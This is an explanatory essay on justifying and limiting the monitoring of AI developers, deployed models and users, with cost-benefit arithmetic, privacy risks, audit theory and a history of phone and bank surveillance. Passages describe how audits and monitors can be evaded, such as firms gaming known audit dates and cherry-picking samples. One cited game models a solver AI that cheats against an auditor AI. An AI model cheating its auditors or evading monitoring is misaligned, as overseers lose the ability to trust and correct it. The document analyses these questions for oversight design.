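# When close monitoring of AI developers and deployed AI models is justified, and which privacy limits should apply

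## Who is monitored, by whom, and what the records reveal

AI monitoring is the collection and review of records about AI systems, the companies that build them and the people who use them, to find dangerous or forbidden activity. A chatbot company's software scans conversations for signs of planned violence. A cloud provider samples its customers' requests, and an outside expert body may read a company's internal test results. Researchers have also proposed checks on the specialised chips in data centres, so that governments could confirm how much computing power a company or country uses for AI. Earlier detection might prevent harms such as cyberattacks or shootings, but the main objection to monitoring is that the records also reveal a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong.

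### The three monitored parties

A monitored party is one whose activity or records somebody else watches. With AI, the monitored parties are usually the developer, the deployed model and the users.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, attract the most concern. An inspector could look at such a company's premises, its compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run models), its internal documents and its staff. These differ a lot in how personal they are. An inspector would learn almost nothing about any individual from a count of the chips in a hall, but a good deal from a log of what researchers typed to each other or to the company's own models.

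A deployed model is one in use by the public or by the developer's own employees. Many models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. A transcript is the stored record of one session. It contains the messages, each use of a tool and any visible reasoning, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads transcripts or actions and flags suspicious ones. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the evidence with advisers from 30 countries, lists what can be monitored: the hardware, the requests going in, the computations inside the model, the visible reasoning and the outputs.

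Users are the remaining party. They are often monitored only incidentally, because the transcripts contain what they wrote.

### Why watching a model usually means reading people

An ordinary coding session can expose private information. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer share information only where appropriate. In one staged case, the user asked the agent to tell Sam, a senior colleague, which files were open so that he could help fix the login code. Two of the open files were relevant to the fault, but another was a draft email to the user's landlord about mould. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, included the landlord email in the list it sent Sam.

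A monitor could catch that mistake only by reading the list and recognizing the private file's name as private. A human reviewer who checked the flag would then learn about the mould too, so the evidence of the agent's mistake would also reveal information about its user.

Real coding sessions contain far more than file names. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) replays recorded coding sessions with different agents. Under its consent form, volunteers share their own messages, the agent's messages, every command and its output, and the contents of every file the agent read or wrote. The study's website deletes keys, passwords, user names and email addresses before the upload. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of coding sessions, drew only on developers who had chosen to publish their logs. It still used one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to remove the passwords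 and keys that open accounts.

Session records can contain credentials that nobody meant to share. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 working sessions and found credential-like strings in 16 of them, across 1,326 records. The record count overstates the number of secrets, because the high-confidence matches included only five distinct keys, and 45 sessions is a small sample. A key can enter a transcript through ordinary debugging. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a command that printed a list of running programs. One line contained the key to a cloud service, and the agent's software added the printout to the transcript. The user had typed no password, and a scanner that looks for the usual "key equals value" pattern could easily have missed the key.

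*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analysed real conversations with commercial GPT models and found personally identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. These figures come from an earlier generation of chatbots, before agents that open files themselves were common. The paper also found that searching for names and addresses misses much of what is sensitive, such as a detailed account of someone's drug use or sexual preferences, so deleting those identifiers leaves that material in the records. This second finding will probably hold for longer than the percentages.

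### Who does the watching

The company that runs the model does most of the monitoring. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all allow their staff or reviewers to read some conversations. Their reasons include safety and improving the product. Reviewers may still read a ChatGPT conversation even if the user has refused to let OpenAI train on it.

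Cloud providers also monitor how people use AI models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and does its own abuse monitoring, and OpenAI has no access to those customers' prompts. Different companies may therefore read the requests of two people using the same model, depending on where each bought the service. Business customers can also take on a monitoring role. When OpenAI agrees not to store a customer's content for abuse monitoring, that customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

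Outside assessors are independent bodies that get access to a company's models, records or staff to judge its risks. Regulators mostly ask for documents. Bengio and colleagues describe new frameworks in the European Union, China and elsewhere that stress transparency, testing and incident reporting, none of which requires officials to read users' transcripts. Under an international agreement on AI, states would also monitor each other, probably by checking each other's chips and data centres.

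### The path of one record

ChatGPT is a useful example because OpenAI has described most of the stages of monitoring a conversation. OpenAI first collects conversations, whether or not it suspects misuse. According to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a normal chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or a workplace policy removes it. When businesses build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs by default. These may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as scores from a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories).

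The next step is automated flagging. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists tools that include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. User reports supplement these tools. Some of this work is offline monitoring, which means reviewing actions after they happen rather than blocking them in real time. Microsoft does both. Its filters check each prompt and answer in real time, while a separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse and may then select a sample of the customer's requests for review. AI models do the first review by default, and people join where necessary.

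At OpenAI, trained staff review what the software flags. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that they also look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, since one message may seem harmless alone. One flagged sentence can therefore expose much of what a person has written. The reviewer may dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or escalate the case to a more senior reviewer, a manager or an outside authority. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases in more depth, and it notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. Banned users can appeal. OpenAI gives no figures for how many conversations reach each stage, so there is little evidence in its account of how well the system works.

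Other companies describe tighter controls on who may read users' conversations. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which sets the rules for its most capable Claude models, no employee can read a stored conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Microsoft's reviewers use secured workstations to retrieve individual requests after a manager approves. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves.

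How long a company keeps a record depends heavily on whether the record has been flagged. The consumer rules in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* have the widest range of retention periods.

| Record | Usual retention | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Saved ChatGPT chat (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons, or if OpenAI has already separated it from the account |
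| Temporary ChatGPT chat (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days | A chat that the user saves follows the normal rules |
| API abuse-monitoring log (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect the service or others from harm |
| Consumer Claude chat (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | If flagged as a violation, up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the classification scores |
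| Business use of the most capable Claude models (Anthropic) | 30 days | Longer if flagged or if the law requires it |
| Gemini chat that a human has reviewed (Tom's Guide) | Up to 3 years | The user's deletion does not shorten this |

Anthropic may keep a score for seven years, five years longer than it keeps the flagged text. Once the text is gone, nobody can check the judgement against it.

Some businesses had arranged for no data retention. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models on every cloud that offers them. Its reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through, and each looks unremarkable alone. This seems to be a good reason to store requests, but it does not by itself show that 30 days is the right period. OpenAI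 still offers the no-retention option but reserves the right to withdraw it from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. Even for customers with no retention, OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for manual review.

### Three kinds of secrecy

People use the word "privacy" for interests that have little in common. Personal privacy belongs to individuals and covers the landlord email or a researcher's message to a colleague. Trade secrets belong to companies and include training methods, source code and unreleased products. Customers have trade secrets too. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026) warns that developers' session records may contain proprietary material as well as identities and communication habits.

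Security secrets are facts or files whose exposure would endanger other people. The main example is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's outputs. Someone who steals them can run the model where its developer can't monitor it, and can try to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of AI companies' voluntary commitments, which found that the companies did worst on securing their weights.

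A single transcript can involve all of these, with a private letter, a company's unreleased code and a working password a few lines apart, but they need different protections. Removing names helps protect the letter's author but not the code. A confidentiality agreement may reassure a company that fears its competitors, but it will not stop a thief who breaks into an assessor's computer. An assessor who questions a model over a secured connection never holds the weights but may still read users' conversations. So when a company refuses access on privacy grounds, it matters a lot which interest it means to protect.

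### What makes monitoring intensive

Monitoring is intensive to the extent that it runs continuously, covers everything, inspects content and ties its findings to named people. A yearly count of chips is mild. A system that stores every message from every account, scans the text and can show it to an employee is intensive in all four respects. Many arrangements fall in between. Microsoft's filters, for instance, check all the traffic, but its automated abuse review stores no text, and its staff see only material that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern. People disagree over whether a scan by software alone counts as reading. The answer seems to depend largely on what the scan can lead to, such as a ban or a call to the police.

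Much of the harm comes from linking records to named people, because small facts add up. UNIAN's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a 2026 study of 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their own data under European law. The researchers found 2,050 stored "memories", notes that the chatbot keeps to personalise its answers. The system had created 96% of them unprompted. About 28% contained personal data and 52% contained psychological characteristics, some of which were guesses. When one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, the system noted that the user loved Nirvana. OpenAI has since replaced that memory system, which was meant for convenience rather than surveillance, but the same records would be just as useful for surveillance. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* raises this concern about profiles built from coding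 sessions and opposes using them for employee surveillance or performance evaluation.

The number of people a monitor exposes for each real case it finds depends on four quantities. Suppose, for example, that a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 10 are harmful.

- The base rate is how common the harmful activity is among everything monitored, here 1 in 10,000.
- The detection rate is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, so 90% if it flags 9 of the 10.
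- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake, and a rate of 1% here means about 1,000 transcripts.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, in this example 9 out of roughly 1,009, or a little under 1%.

A company could truthfully advertise the 90%, while its reviewers spent nearly all their time reading the conversations of innocent people.

Anyone who proposes close monitoring of AI developers, models or users has to answer three questions. When is the potential harm serious enough, and monitoring effective enough, to justify the burdens it imposes? What have similar schemes been shown to achieve? And what limits should apply to what monitors collect, how long they keep it and whether they may use it for another purpose?

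## How to tell whether monitoring is worth its cost

A monitoring scheme is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. As it stands that test is almost empty, but it becomes useful if one splits both sides into parts that somebody could estimate. For a single year:

*Net benefit = (P × D × A × H) + deterrence − costs*

P is the chance of a serious incident during the year. D is the extra share of such incidents that the scheme would detect in time, compared with the next less intrusive option. A is the share of the harm that people could still avert after the warning, and H is the size of the harm. The costs are the money spent on running the system, the time people spend reviewing its flags, the damage from false accusations, the loss of privacy and the risk that the stored records leak. (Courts apply a separate test of proportionality, which can forbid a scheme that passes this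 one.)

The first four terms are multiplied together, so a low value for any one of them reduces the product. For example, a monitor that reliably discovers theft of model weights a week after it happens has a high detection rate, but A is close to zero, and so is the benefit.

Suppose an AI company already reviews a random sample of its agents' transcripts and is deciding whether to store and scan all of them. It estimates a 2% chance each year of a serious incident that would cause $1 billion in harm. Full scanning would detect an extra 30% of incidents in time for staff to avert half the harm. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.50 × $1 billion, or $3 million a year. If full scanning costs $5 million a year, counting every burden, it is worth doing only if deterrence adds at least $2 million a year in benefits.

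The table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the scheme to break even.

| Input | Value in the example | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious incident in a year | 2% | About 3.3% |
| Extra share detected in time | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the harm then averted | 50% | About 83% |
| Harm at stake | $1 billion | About $1.7 billion |

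Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of an unprecedented incident precisely enough to tell 2% from 3.3%, so the calculation can't settle a case this close. It can still help find the source of a disagreement, since two people who argue bitterly about privacy may differ mainly over whether the yearly chance is 2% or 4%. It can also rule out some schemes. If this one cost $50 million, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a billion-dollar incident were at least 33% every year.

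### Costs that fall on other people

The company's accounts will show what it spends on operation and review. The other burdens fall largely on employees and users, and a company can easily leave them out when it calculates the total itself.

IBM's 2025 study of data breaches put the global average cost at $4.44 million per breach, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). At that average, a 5% yearly chance of a leak would add about $220,000 to the scheme's expected yearly cost. This is probably too low for a store of transcripts, because the average covers only what the breached organisation pays, not the harm to people whose messages become public. The same study found that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach had no access controls on their AI systems, so a company should check before assuming that its own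 leak risk is small.

Privacy loss is harder to price, partly because the estimate depends heavily on how people are asked. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a ratio of 5.5 between what people demand to give up privacy and what they would pay to get it. Suppose the company's $5 million included $1 million for privacy, based on what its staff would pay to avoid the scanning. Asking instead what compensation they would accept could raise that item to $5.5 million, the total to $9.5 million, and the break-even chance from 3.3% to 6.3%. The higher figure seems more appropriate when the scheme would take away privacy that people already have.

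Monitoring also carries the risk that somebody will later use the system for a different purpose. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a "surveillance trap", in which an institution builds infrastructure to protect people, and then it or a successor uses that infrastructure to control them. They recommend judicial authorisation, transparency and purpose limitation, which bars using data for anything but its original purpose. This risk is hard to quantify, but leaving it out of the assessment means assuming it is zero.

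### Counting only the added detection

D is easy to overstate if you use the monitor's overall detection rate, which includes cases that existing checks would find anyway. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases adds very little if existing checks already find 85% of them.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to grade audits of AI agents, defines an audit's contribution as the chance of catching a fault that the audited party missed. Suppose a company misses 20% of faults and an outside reviewer also misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, only 4% of faults are missed by both, so the reviewer catches four fifths of the faults the company missed. If both rely on the same AI model and share its weaknesses, they may miss exactly the same faults, in which case the reviewer catches none of those the company missed.

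Review helps only if the reviewer reports the faults they find. The paper's model sets the chance of reporting at 0.6, 0.9 or 1.0, depending on how independent the reviewer is, and counts no benefit from review when the reviewer and the reviewed are the same party. These values are assumptions that nobody has measured, but they show how much unreported faults can reduce the benefit of review. If a reviewer catches half of the missed faults and reports 60% of those, only 30% of the missed faults get reported, as in the example above.

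A random sample is often the next less intrusive option. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the chance that a sample includes at least one bad record as 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the share of records sampled and k is the number of bad ones. With a 10% sample, the chance is above 99% if there are fifty bad records, but only 10% if there is one. The reviewer still has to recognise a bad record once it is selected.

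This makes a large difference to D. If a company wants to know whether misconduct is widespread among its agents, reading every session adds almost nothing, because the company could learn that from a tenth of them. If it is looking for a single disastrous session, reading them all could raise the chance of finding that session by as much as 90 percentage points.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) contains a similar calculation for a different problem: staff at AI companies may stop understanding research that AI has largely carried out. The paper proposes auditing some of the work to test whether people understand it. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits in a quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, the same chance requires 459 audits. The paper therefore recommends that, when failures are less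 common, auditors also use risk cues such as automated signs that no human reviewed a piece of work. Using these cues is a middle course between a small random sample and reading everything, and any proposal for full monitoring should also have to show that it works better than this.

### Rare dangers and false flags

Full monitoring thus adds most when the danger is rare, which is also when it produces the most false alarms per real case. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users and one in a million is dangerous, or 900 people. A monitor detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Both rates would be very good for a system that reads ordinary conversation.

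| Scheme | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan all 900 million users | 810 | About 900,000 | 0.09% |
| The same, then human reviewers who confirm 90% of real cases and clear 99% of false ones | 729 | About 9,000 | 7.5% |
| Scan only a higher-risk group of 900,000 users, including 300 of the dangerous ones | 270 | About 900 | 23% |

The company would flag about 1,100 harmless people for every dangerous one. To flag equal numbers of each, it would have to cut the false positive rate to less than one in a million. Human review helps a lot, but even careful reviewers would wrongly accuse about 12 people for each dangerous person they confirmed. Narrowing the search improves precision further but misses two thirds of the dangerous users.

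The main problem is that strangers read the private conversations of 900,000 people who have done nothing wrong, and that some of those people then lose their accounts or get a visit from the police. Reviewers' wages are a smaller problem. At ten minutes a flag, reviewing 900,000 flags takes about 150,000 hours, roughly the yearly work of 80 to 85 people, which a large AI company could afford.

A monitor with low precision can still be worth its cost. If each false flag does $20 of damage, the total is $18 million, and each correct flag needs to be worth about $22,000 to break even. A 1% chance of preventing a $10 million harm would be worth more than that. If every flag instead led straight to a police visit, and a mistaken visit did $2,000 of damage, each correct flag would need to be worth about $2.2 million. So a monitor may be acceptable if its flags lead only to another automated check,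 but indefensible with the same error rates if they lead straight to police visits.

Counting all 810 correct flags would also overstate the benefit. Some of the dangerous users would never have acted, and a relative or the police might have noticed others anyway. Only the remaining cases count toward D.

A monitor can reach a 100% detection rate by flagging everyone, so *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* calls for reporting a false-flag rate alongside the detection rate whenever someone has measured an auditor's performance. For monitoring at the scale of a popular chatbot, a reader would also need to know how common the targeted behavior is. This base rate is usually the least certain of the three figures.

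### When the threat of inspection deters

Monitoring may also prevent incidents by making misconduct too risky to be worthwhile. Deterring an incident avoids all of its harm, rather than only the part that detection would avoid. In the company's case, the $2 million shortfall would disappear if full scanning deterred about 12% of incidents.

The basic reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that an offender compares the gain from a violation with the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty (recounted in Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, 2026). A firm that reasons this way complies when the expected penalty exceeds its gain. If cheating saves the firm $10 million and the penalty is $100 million, it complies as long as it thinks the chance of being caught is above 10%.

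Darapaneni and colleagues apply this to India's data protection law. In their model, a firm complies if k < ρ(F + L), where k is the yearly cost of complying, F the fine, L the loss of reputation and ρ the chance that a breach both happens and leads to a sanction. In their example, compliance costs 100 million rupees, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion and the reputational loss is 1 billion, so a firm complies if ρ is above roughly 3%. They conclude that with fines already this large, the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. This seems right for their example, although they assumed the figure for reputational loss.

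The same reasoning is weaker for the gravest AI risks. No penalty can take more from a company than it owns, so a company that already expects to go bankrupt has little to fear from a larger penalty. Fines can make developers more careful, but they have no effect on accidents the developers didn't foresee. And some people who want to do harm don't care what happens to them afterwards.

### Repeated inspections

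An inspector rarely checks everything at once. Darapaneni and colleagues consider an auditor who inspects m of a firm's n safeguards and notices a defect in an inspected safeguard with probability d. Over c audits, the chance of catching one particular defect is:

*1 − (1 − dm/n)^c*

If each audit inspects 8 of 20 safeguards and has a 0.8 probability of detecting a defect in a safeguard it inspects, the chance of finding a given defect is 0.32 for one audit and 0.686 over three. If the audits are annual, a defect present from the start has nearly a one in three chance of going undetected for three years.

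The book concludes that regulators should improve d or get better at choosing which safeguards to inspect, and that they do not need more auditors. The formula only partly supports this. Perfect tests of the same 8 safeguards would raise one audit's chance of success from 0.32 to 0.40, while inspecting all 20 with the existing tests would raise it to 0.80. The case for better tests therefore rests mainly on cost, because automated checks are cheaper to repeat than human inspections.

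The formula also assumes that an auditor who misses a defect has the same chance of finding it in the next audit, which may be too optimistic. If the auditor's methods can never reveal 20% of defects, the chance of finding a defect over three audits falls from 0.686 to about 0.63, and more audits could never raise it above 0.80. A second auditor with different methods would then be more useful than another audit by the first.

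### Why higher penalties can reduce inspection

When violations are rare, most inspections find nothing, so an agency or company under pressure to save money will cut them. Agarwal and colleagues analyze this incentive as a game between two AI models in training, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the answers. The same algebra applies to a firm and a regulator.

The game has a balance point at which neither side gains by changing how often it cheats or inspects. The inspection rate at that point equals the firm's gain from cheating divided by the gap between its payoff for good conduct and its payoff when caught. If the gain is 10 and the gap is 100, the inspector checks 10% of the time. If the gap is 200, the rate falls to 5%.

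At the balance point, the firm's compliance rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Suppose the inspector gains 10 from a catch, loses 1 on each inspection and loses a further 2 on each false accusation. Compliance then settles at 75%, and a heavier fine leads to fewer inspections without raising that rate. The paper finds that the balance point is generally unstable, so in practice the two sides might never settle there. Inspection could instead rise after a scandal and fall after a period of good behaviour.

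The result changes if the inspector makes a binding commitment beforehand. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an authority that announces how often it will audit different claims for benefits or credit, and then keeps to those rates. They prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help the authority in that setting, even if claimants respond in the way that is worst for it. A law that fixes a minimum inspection rate, with a budget that does not shrink after a quiet year, would bring an AI regulator closer to this case.

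### How firms adapt to a known schedule

An inspector should commit to how often it will audit but keep the dates secret. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a measured result to an auditor in each of twelve rounds. One version of the firm knew which rounds the auditor would check, so it reported truthfully in those rounds and overstated its result by five percentage points in the others. None of the five auditing policies ever detected the overstatements. One policy was designed to audit more often after any suspicious gap, but its audits never found one.

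Burnat and Davidson then kept the randomly drawn dates private. They tried one firm that always overstated its result and another that guessed the dates, and the auditor caught both in all 30 runs, usually within the first few rounds. The firms could know how the auditor drew the dates, as long as they didn't know which dates were drawn.

Secret audit dates do not stop every kind of evasion. Another simulated firm cut the number of cases behind its report from 1,000 to 100. This widened the auditor's margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 10, so an overstatement of five points passed even when the auditor checked. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught the firm at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest firm that had few cases. The simulation uses no data on real companies, so it does not show how common such behaviour is, but a regulator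 could cheaply test its own plans against these tactics.

A company that draws its own sample can avoid detection even more easily, by redrawing until it likes the result. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 records, of which 10 are bad. A company that discloses one honest 10% sample escapes detection 35% of the time. If it secretly draws five such samples and chooses which to disclose, it escapes 88% of the time.

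### How false sanctions drive honest firms away

Firms can also leave a voluntary scheme if they dislike its terms. An honest firm joins if membership is worth more to it than the cost of following the rules plus the expected loss from being penalized by mistake. A member stays honest if the gain from cheating is less than the penalty multiplied by how much cheating raises the chance of being penalized.

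Suppose a firm gains $10 million a year from membership after paying the cost of following the rules, and would gain $60 million by cheating. A firm that cheats has a 50% chance of being sanctioned, and an honest firm has a 5% chance. The penalty must then exceed about $133 million to deter cheating, but stay below $200 million so that honest firms don't leave.

If the chance of a false sanction doubles to 10%, deterrence requires a penalty above $150 million, but honest firms leave if the penalty exceeds $100 million. No penalty can therefore both restrain dishonest firms and keep honest ones in the scheme, and a larger fine would give honest firms more reason to leave.

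Better detection can make a workable penalty possible. If firms that cheat faced a 90% chance of a sanction, any penalty between $75 million and $100 million would work, even if honest firms faced a 10% chance of being sanctioned by mistake. But the improvement has to come from better evidence. An inspector who catches more cheats by lowering the standard of proof will also punish more honest firms, and there may again be no penalty that works.

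### The argument from catastrophic stakes

A large enough H can outweigh weakness in the other terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known argument for surveillance rests on stakes of this size. His vulnerable world hypothesis, quoted in Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world becomes much better able to police individuals and coordinate states.

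The argument for surveillance starts with a hypothetical in which somebody finds an easy way to destroy a city with materials that are available everywhere, and the method spreads. Among billions of people, a few would use it regardless of the consequences to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". Threats of punishment would not stop them, censorship would come too late, and nobody could withdraw common materials from sale. The remaining option is to catch people while they are preparing, which requires watching everybody closely enough to notice. Such a system would take years to build and the method might spread within days, so governments would have to build it before they knew they needed it.

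Bostrom illustrated the extreme case with a compulsory device worn around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send everything to software that flags suspicious activity for officers to review. He suggested that this could become affordable if the price fell to around $140 per person a year.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason in favour of surveillance, to weigh against other reasons, but he did not recommend building a surveillance system. Critics who treat his argument as a finished policy misread it. When *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* attacked the proposal, a commenter pointed out that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance himself and makes the strength of his argument roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

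Even so, one can object that stakes this large would justify anything. Suppose the harm is $100 trillion, close to a year of the world's economic output, and the other figures from the company's case stay the same. The $5 million scheme then breaks even at a yearly chance of catastrophe of about one in three million. Nobody can distinguish a chance of one in three million from one in three billion, so an advocate could win approval for almost any scheme by describing a terrible enough outcome, and opponents could argue for the opposite policy in the same way.

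One reply is that the size of the harm is multiplied by D, what the scheme adds, so if D is zero, the benefit is zero however large the harm. For example, scanning every conversation on one company's chatbot does nothing to detect a person who plans an attack with a freely downloaded model on his own computer. An advocate who cites the end of civilisation still has to show, preferably with tests, that the proposed monitoring would catch something a narrower measure would miss.

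This reply rules out useless schemes but solves only part of the problem. An advocate can always claim that D is slightly above zero, and if H is large enough, even a tiny D is enough to justify a scheme. Two further constraints seem necessary.

One check is to count costs at the same scale as benefits. Providing the imagined neck-worn device to eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Even if it detected an extra 90% of catastrophes and averted all the harm from each, the yearly chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe would have to be above 1.2% to cover the running cost alone, before counting any loss of privacy. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will put the harm far higher than $100 trillion, so the running cost will hardly matter to them.

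The other constraint applies however high H is: the assessment must count the catastrophes monitoring could cause as well as those it could prevent. A system that can watch everybody could help a government stay in power permanently. If the system lowers the yearly chance of a devastating attack by one in a thousand but raises the chance of a lasting worldwide dictatorship by the same amount, it has a net benefit only if the attack would be worse than the dictatorship. Assuming larger stakes does not strengthen the case for monitoring, because the harm that surveillance might do increases by the same factor.

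Several critics raise this concern about power. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, which lowers P, and that worldwide surveillance affects the likelihood of a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove. It concludes that such surveillance is not currently a good idea. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask whether security policies justified by human survival would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

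Ćirković adds that surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to stop. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who would want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after persecution in the Cultural Revolution. If he is right, oppressive monitoring would raise P. However, a novel is weak evidence for how people become violent, and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect. He also suggests two less intrusive measures, which are mapping in advance which technologies are likely to be dangerous and working against totalitarian ideologies. He presents them as additions to Bostrom's proposals, but under this section's test they would also raise the standard that surveillance has to meet, since D counts only what a less intrusive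 option would have missed.

The argument from stakes is much stronger when only a few parties could cause the harm. Suppose 20 companies could train a dangerous model and one of them was secretly doing so. Inspectors who detect 90% of violators and wrongly suspect 5% of honest companies would expect about one false suspicion for each correct one, compared with about 1,100 in the chatbot example. The companies would also have lawyers and the means to contest a mistake, which most of the 900,000 wrongly flagged users would not. Their employees are in a weaker position, and if inspectors move from examining chips and test results to reading staff messages, they bring back much of the loss of privacy that monitoring so few companies had seemed to avoid.

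## What phone, bank and image surveillance achieved for their cost

Governments have monitored phone calls, bank payments and online images on a huge scale for years, so there is evidence about quantities that we can only guess for AI. The most useful of these quantities is D, the extra detection a scheme adds to what a less intrusive one would find. Only the phone programmes have had a public review that tried to determine D case by case.

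### American phone records

From 2006, the US National Security Agency (NSA) used section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call but not its content, and the agency kept them for five years. Once an official had found reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism, analysts could look up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach about a million numbers.

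Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, reviewed it with access to classified files. Its chairman told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014) that the board had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

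Intelligence agencies had put forward twelve cases as successes for the bulk collection of phone records. For each one, the board asked whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting a particular suspect's records from the phone company, which the law already allowed. It found no concrete result that depended on the advantages of bulk collection over such requests. Bulk collection was faster, it went back five years when companies had to keep records for only 18 months, and it showed contacts of contacts at once.

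For example, the NSA discovered the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway by intercepting emails to an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and the FBI then identified the sender, Najibullah Zazi, with a targeted request for records. The phone database later supplied an accomplice's phone number, but the FBI already knew about him. In five of the twelve cases, the database only helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. This can save investigators from chasing false leads, but the board doubted that it justified collecting everybody's call records.

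Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who phoned an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA was already listening to the safe house's calls, so it did not need the whole country's records to trace them. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and failed to tell the FBI.

Seven years may be too short to judge protection against rare attacks. A programme that stops one attack every 20 years on average has about a 70% chance of stopping none in seven. The board accepted that a tool can be valuable without foiling a plot by itself, and two of its five members disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme. However, the board had also looked for smaller contributions, and most of those it found duplicated the FBI's own work. Medine argued that a programme that harms privacy so seriously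 needs strong evidence that it works, and that the government has to provide that evidence.

In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of a suspect. The NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, including duplicates, covering more than 19 million phone numbers. A 2020 review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the records had led to only 15 intelligence reports and had given the FBI unique information in two instances. The programme cost about $100 million before the NSA suspended it in 2019, or roughly $50 million per instance.

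That price would be reasonable if each lead had a 5% chance of preventing an attack that would do $1 billion of harm. One lead prompted the FBI to open an investigation, but that is much less than preventing an attack. PCLOB attributed some of the poor results to changes in technology since the original programme began.

### Reports from banks

American banks and other businesses have to report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, as well as cash transactions above $10,000, even if nothing looks wrong. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports. Including smaller categories, the total was 28.7 million, which the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the system, calculates as about 78,000 a day. About three quarters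 of the reports were therefore filed only because someone used a lot of cash.

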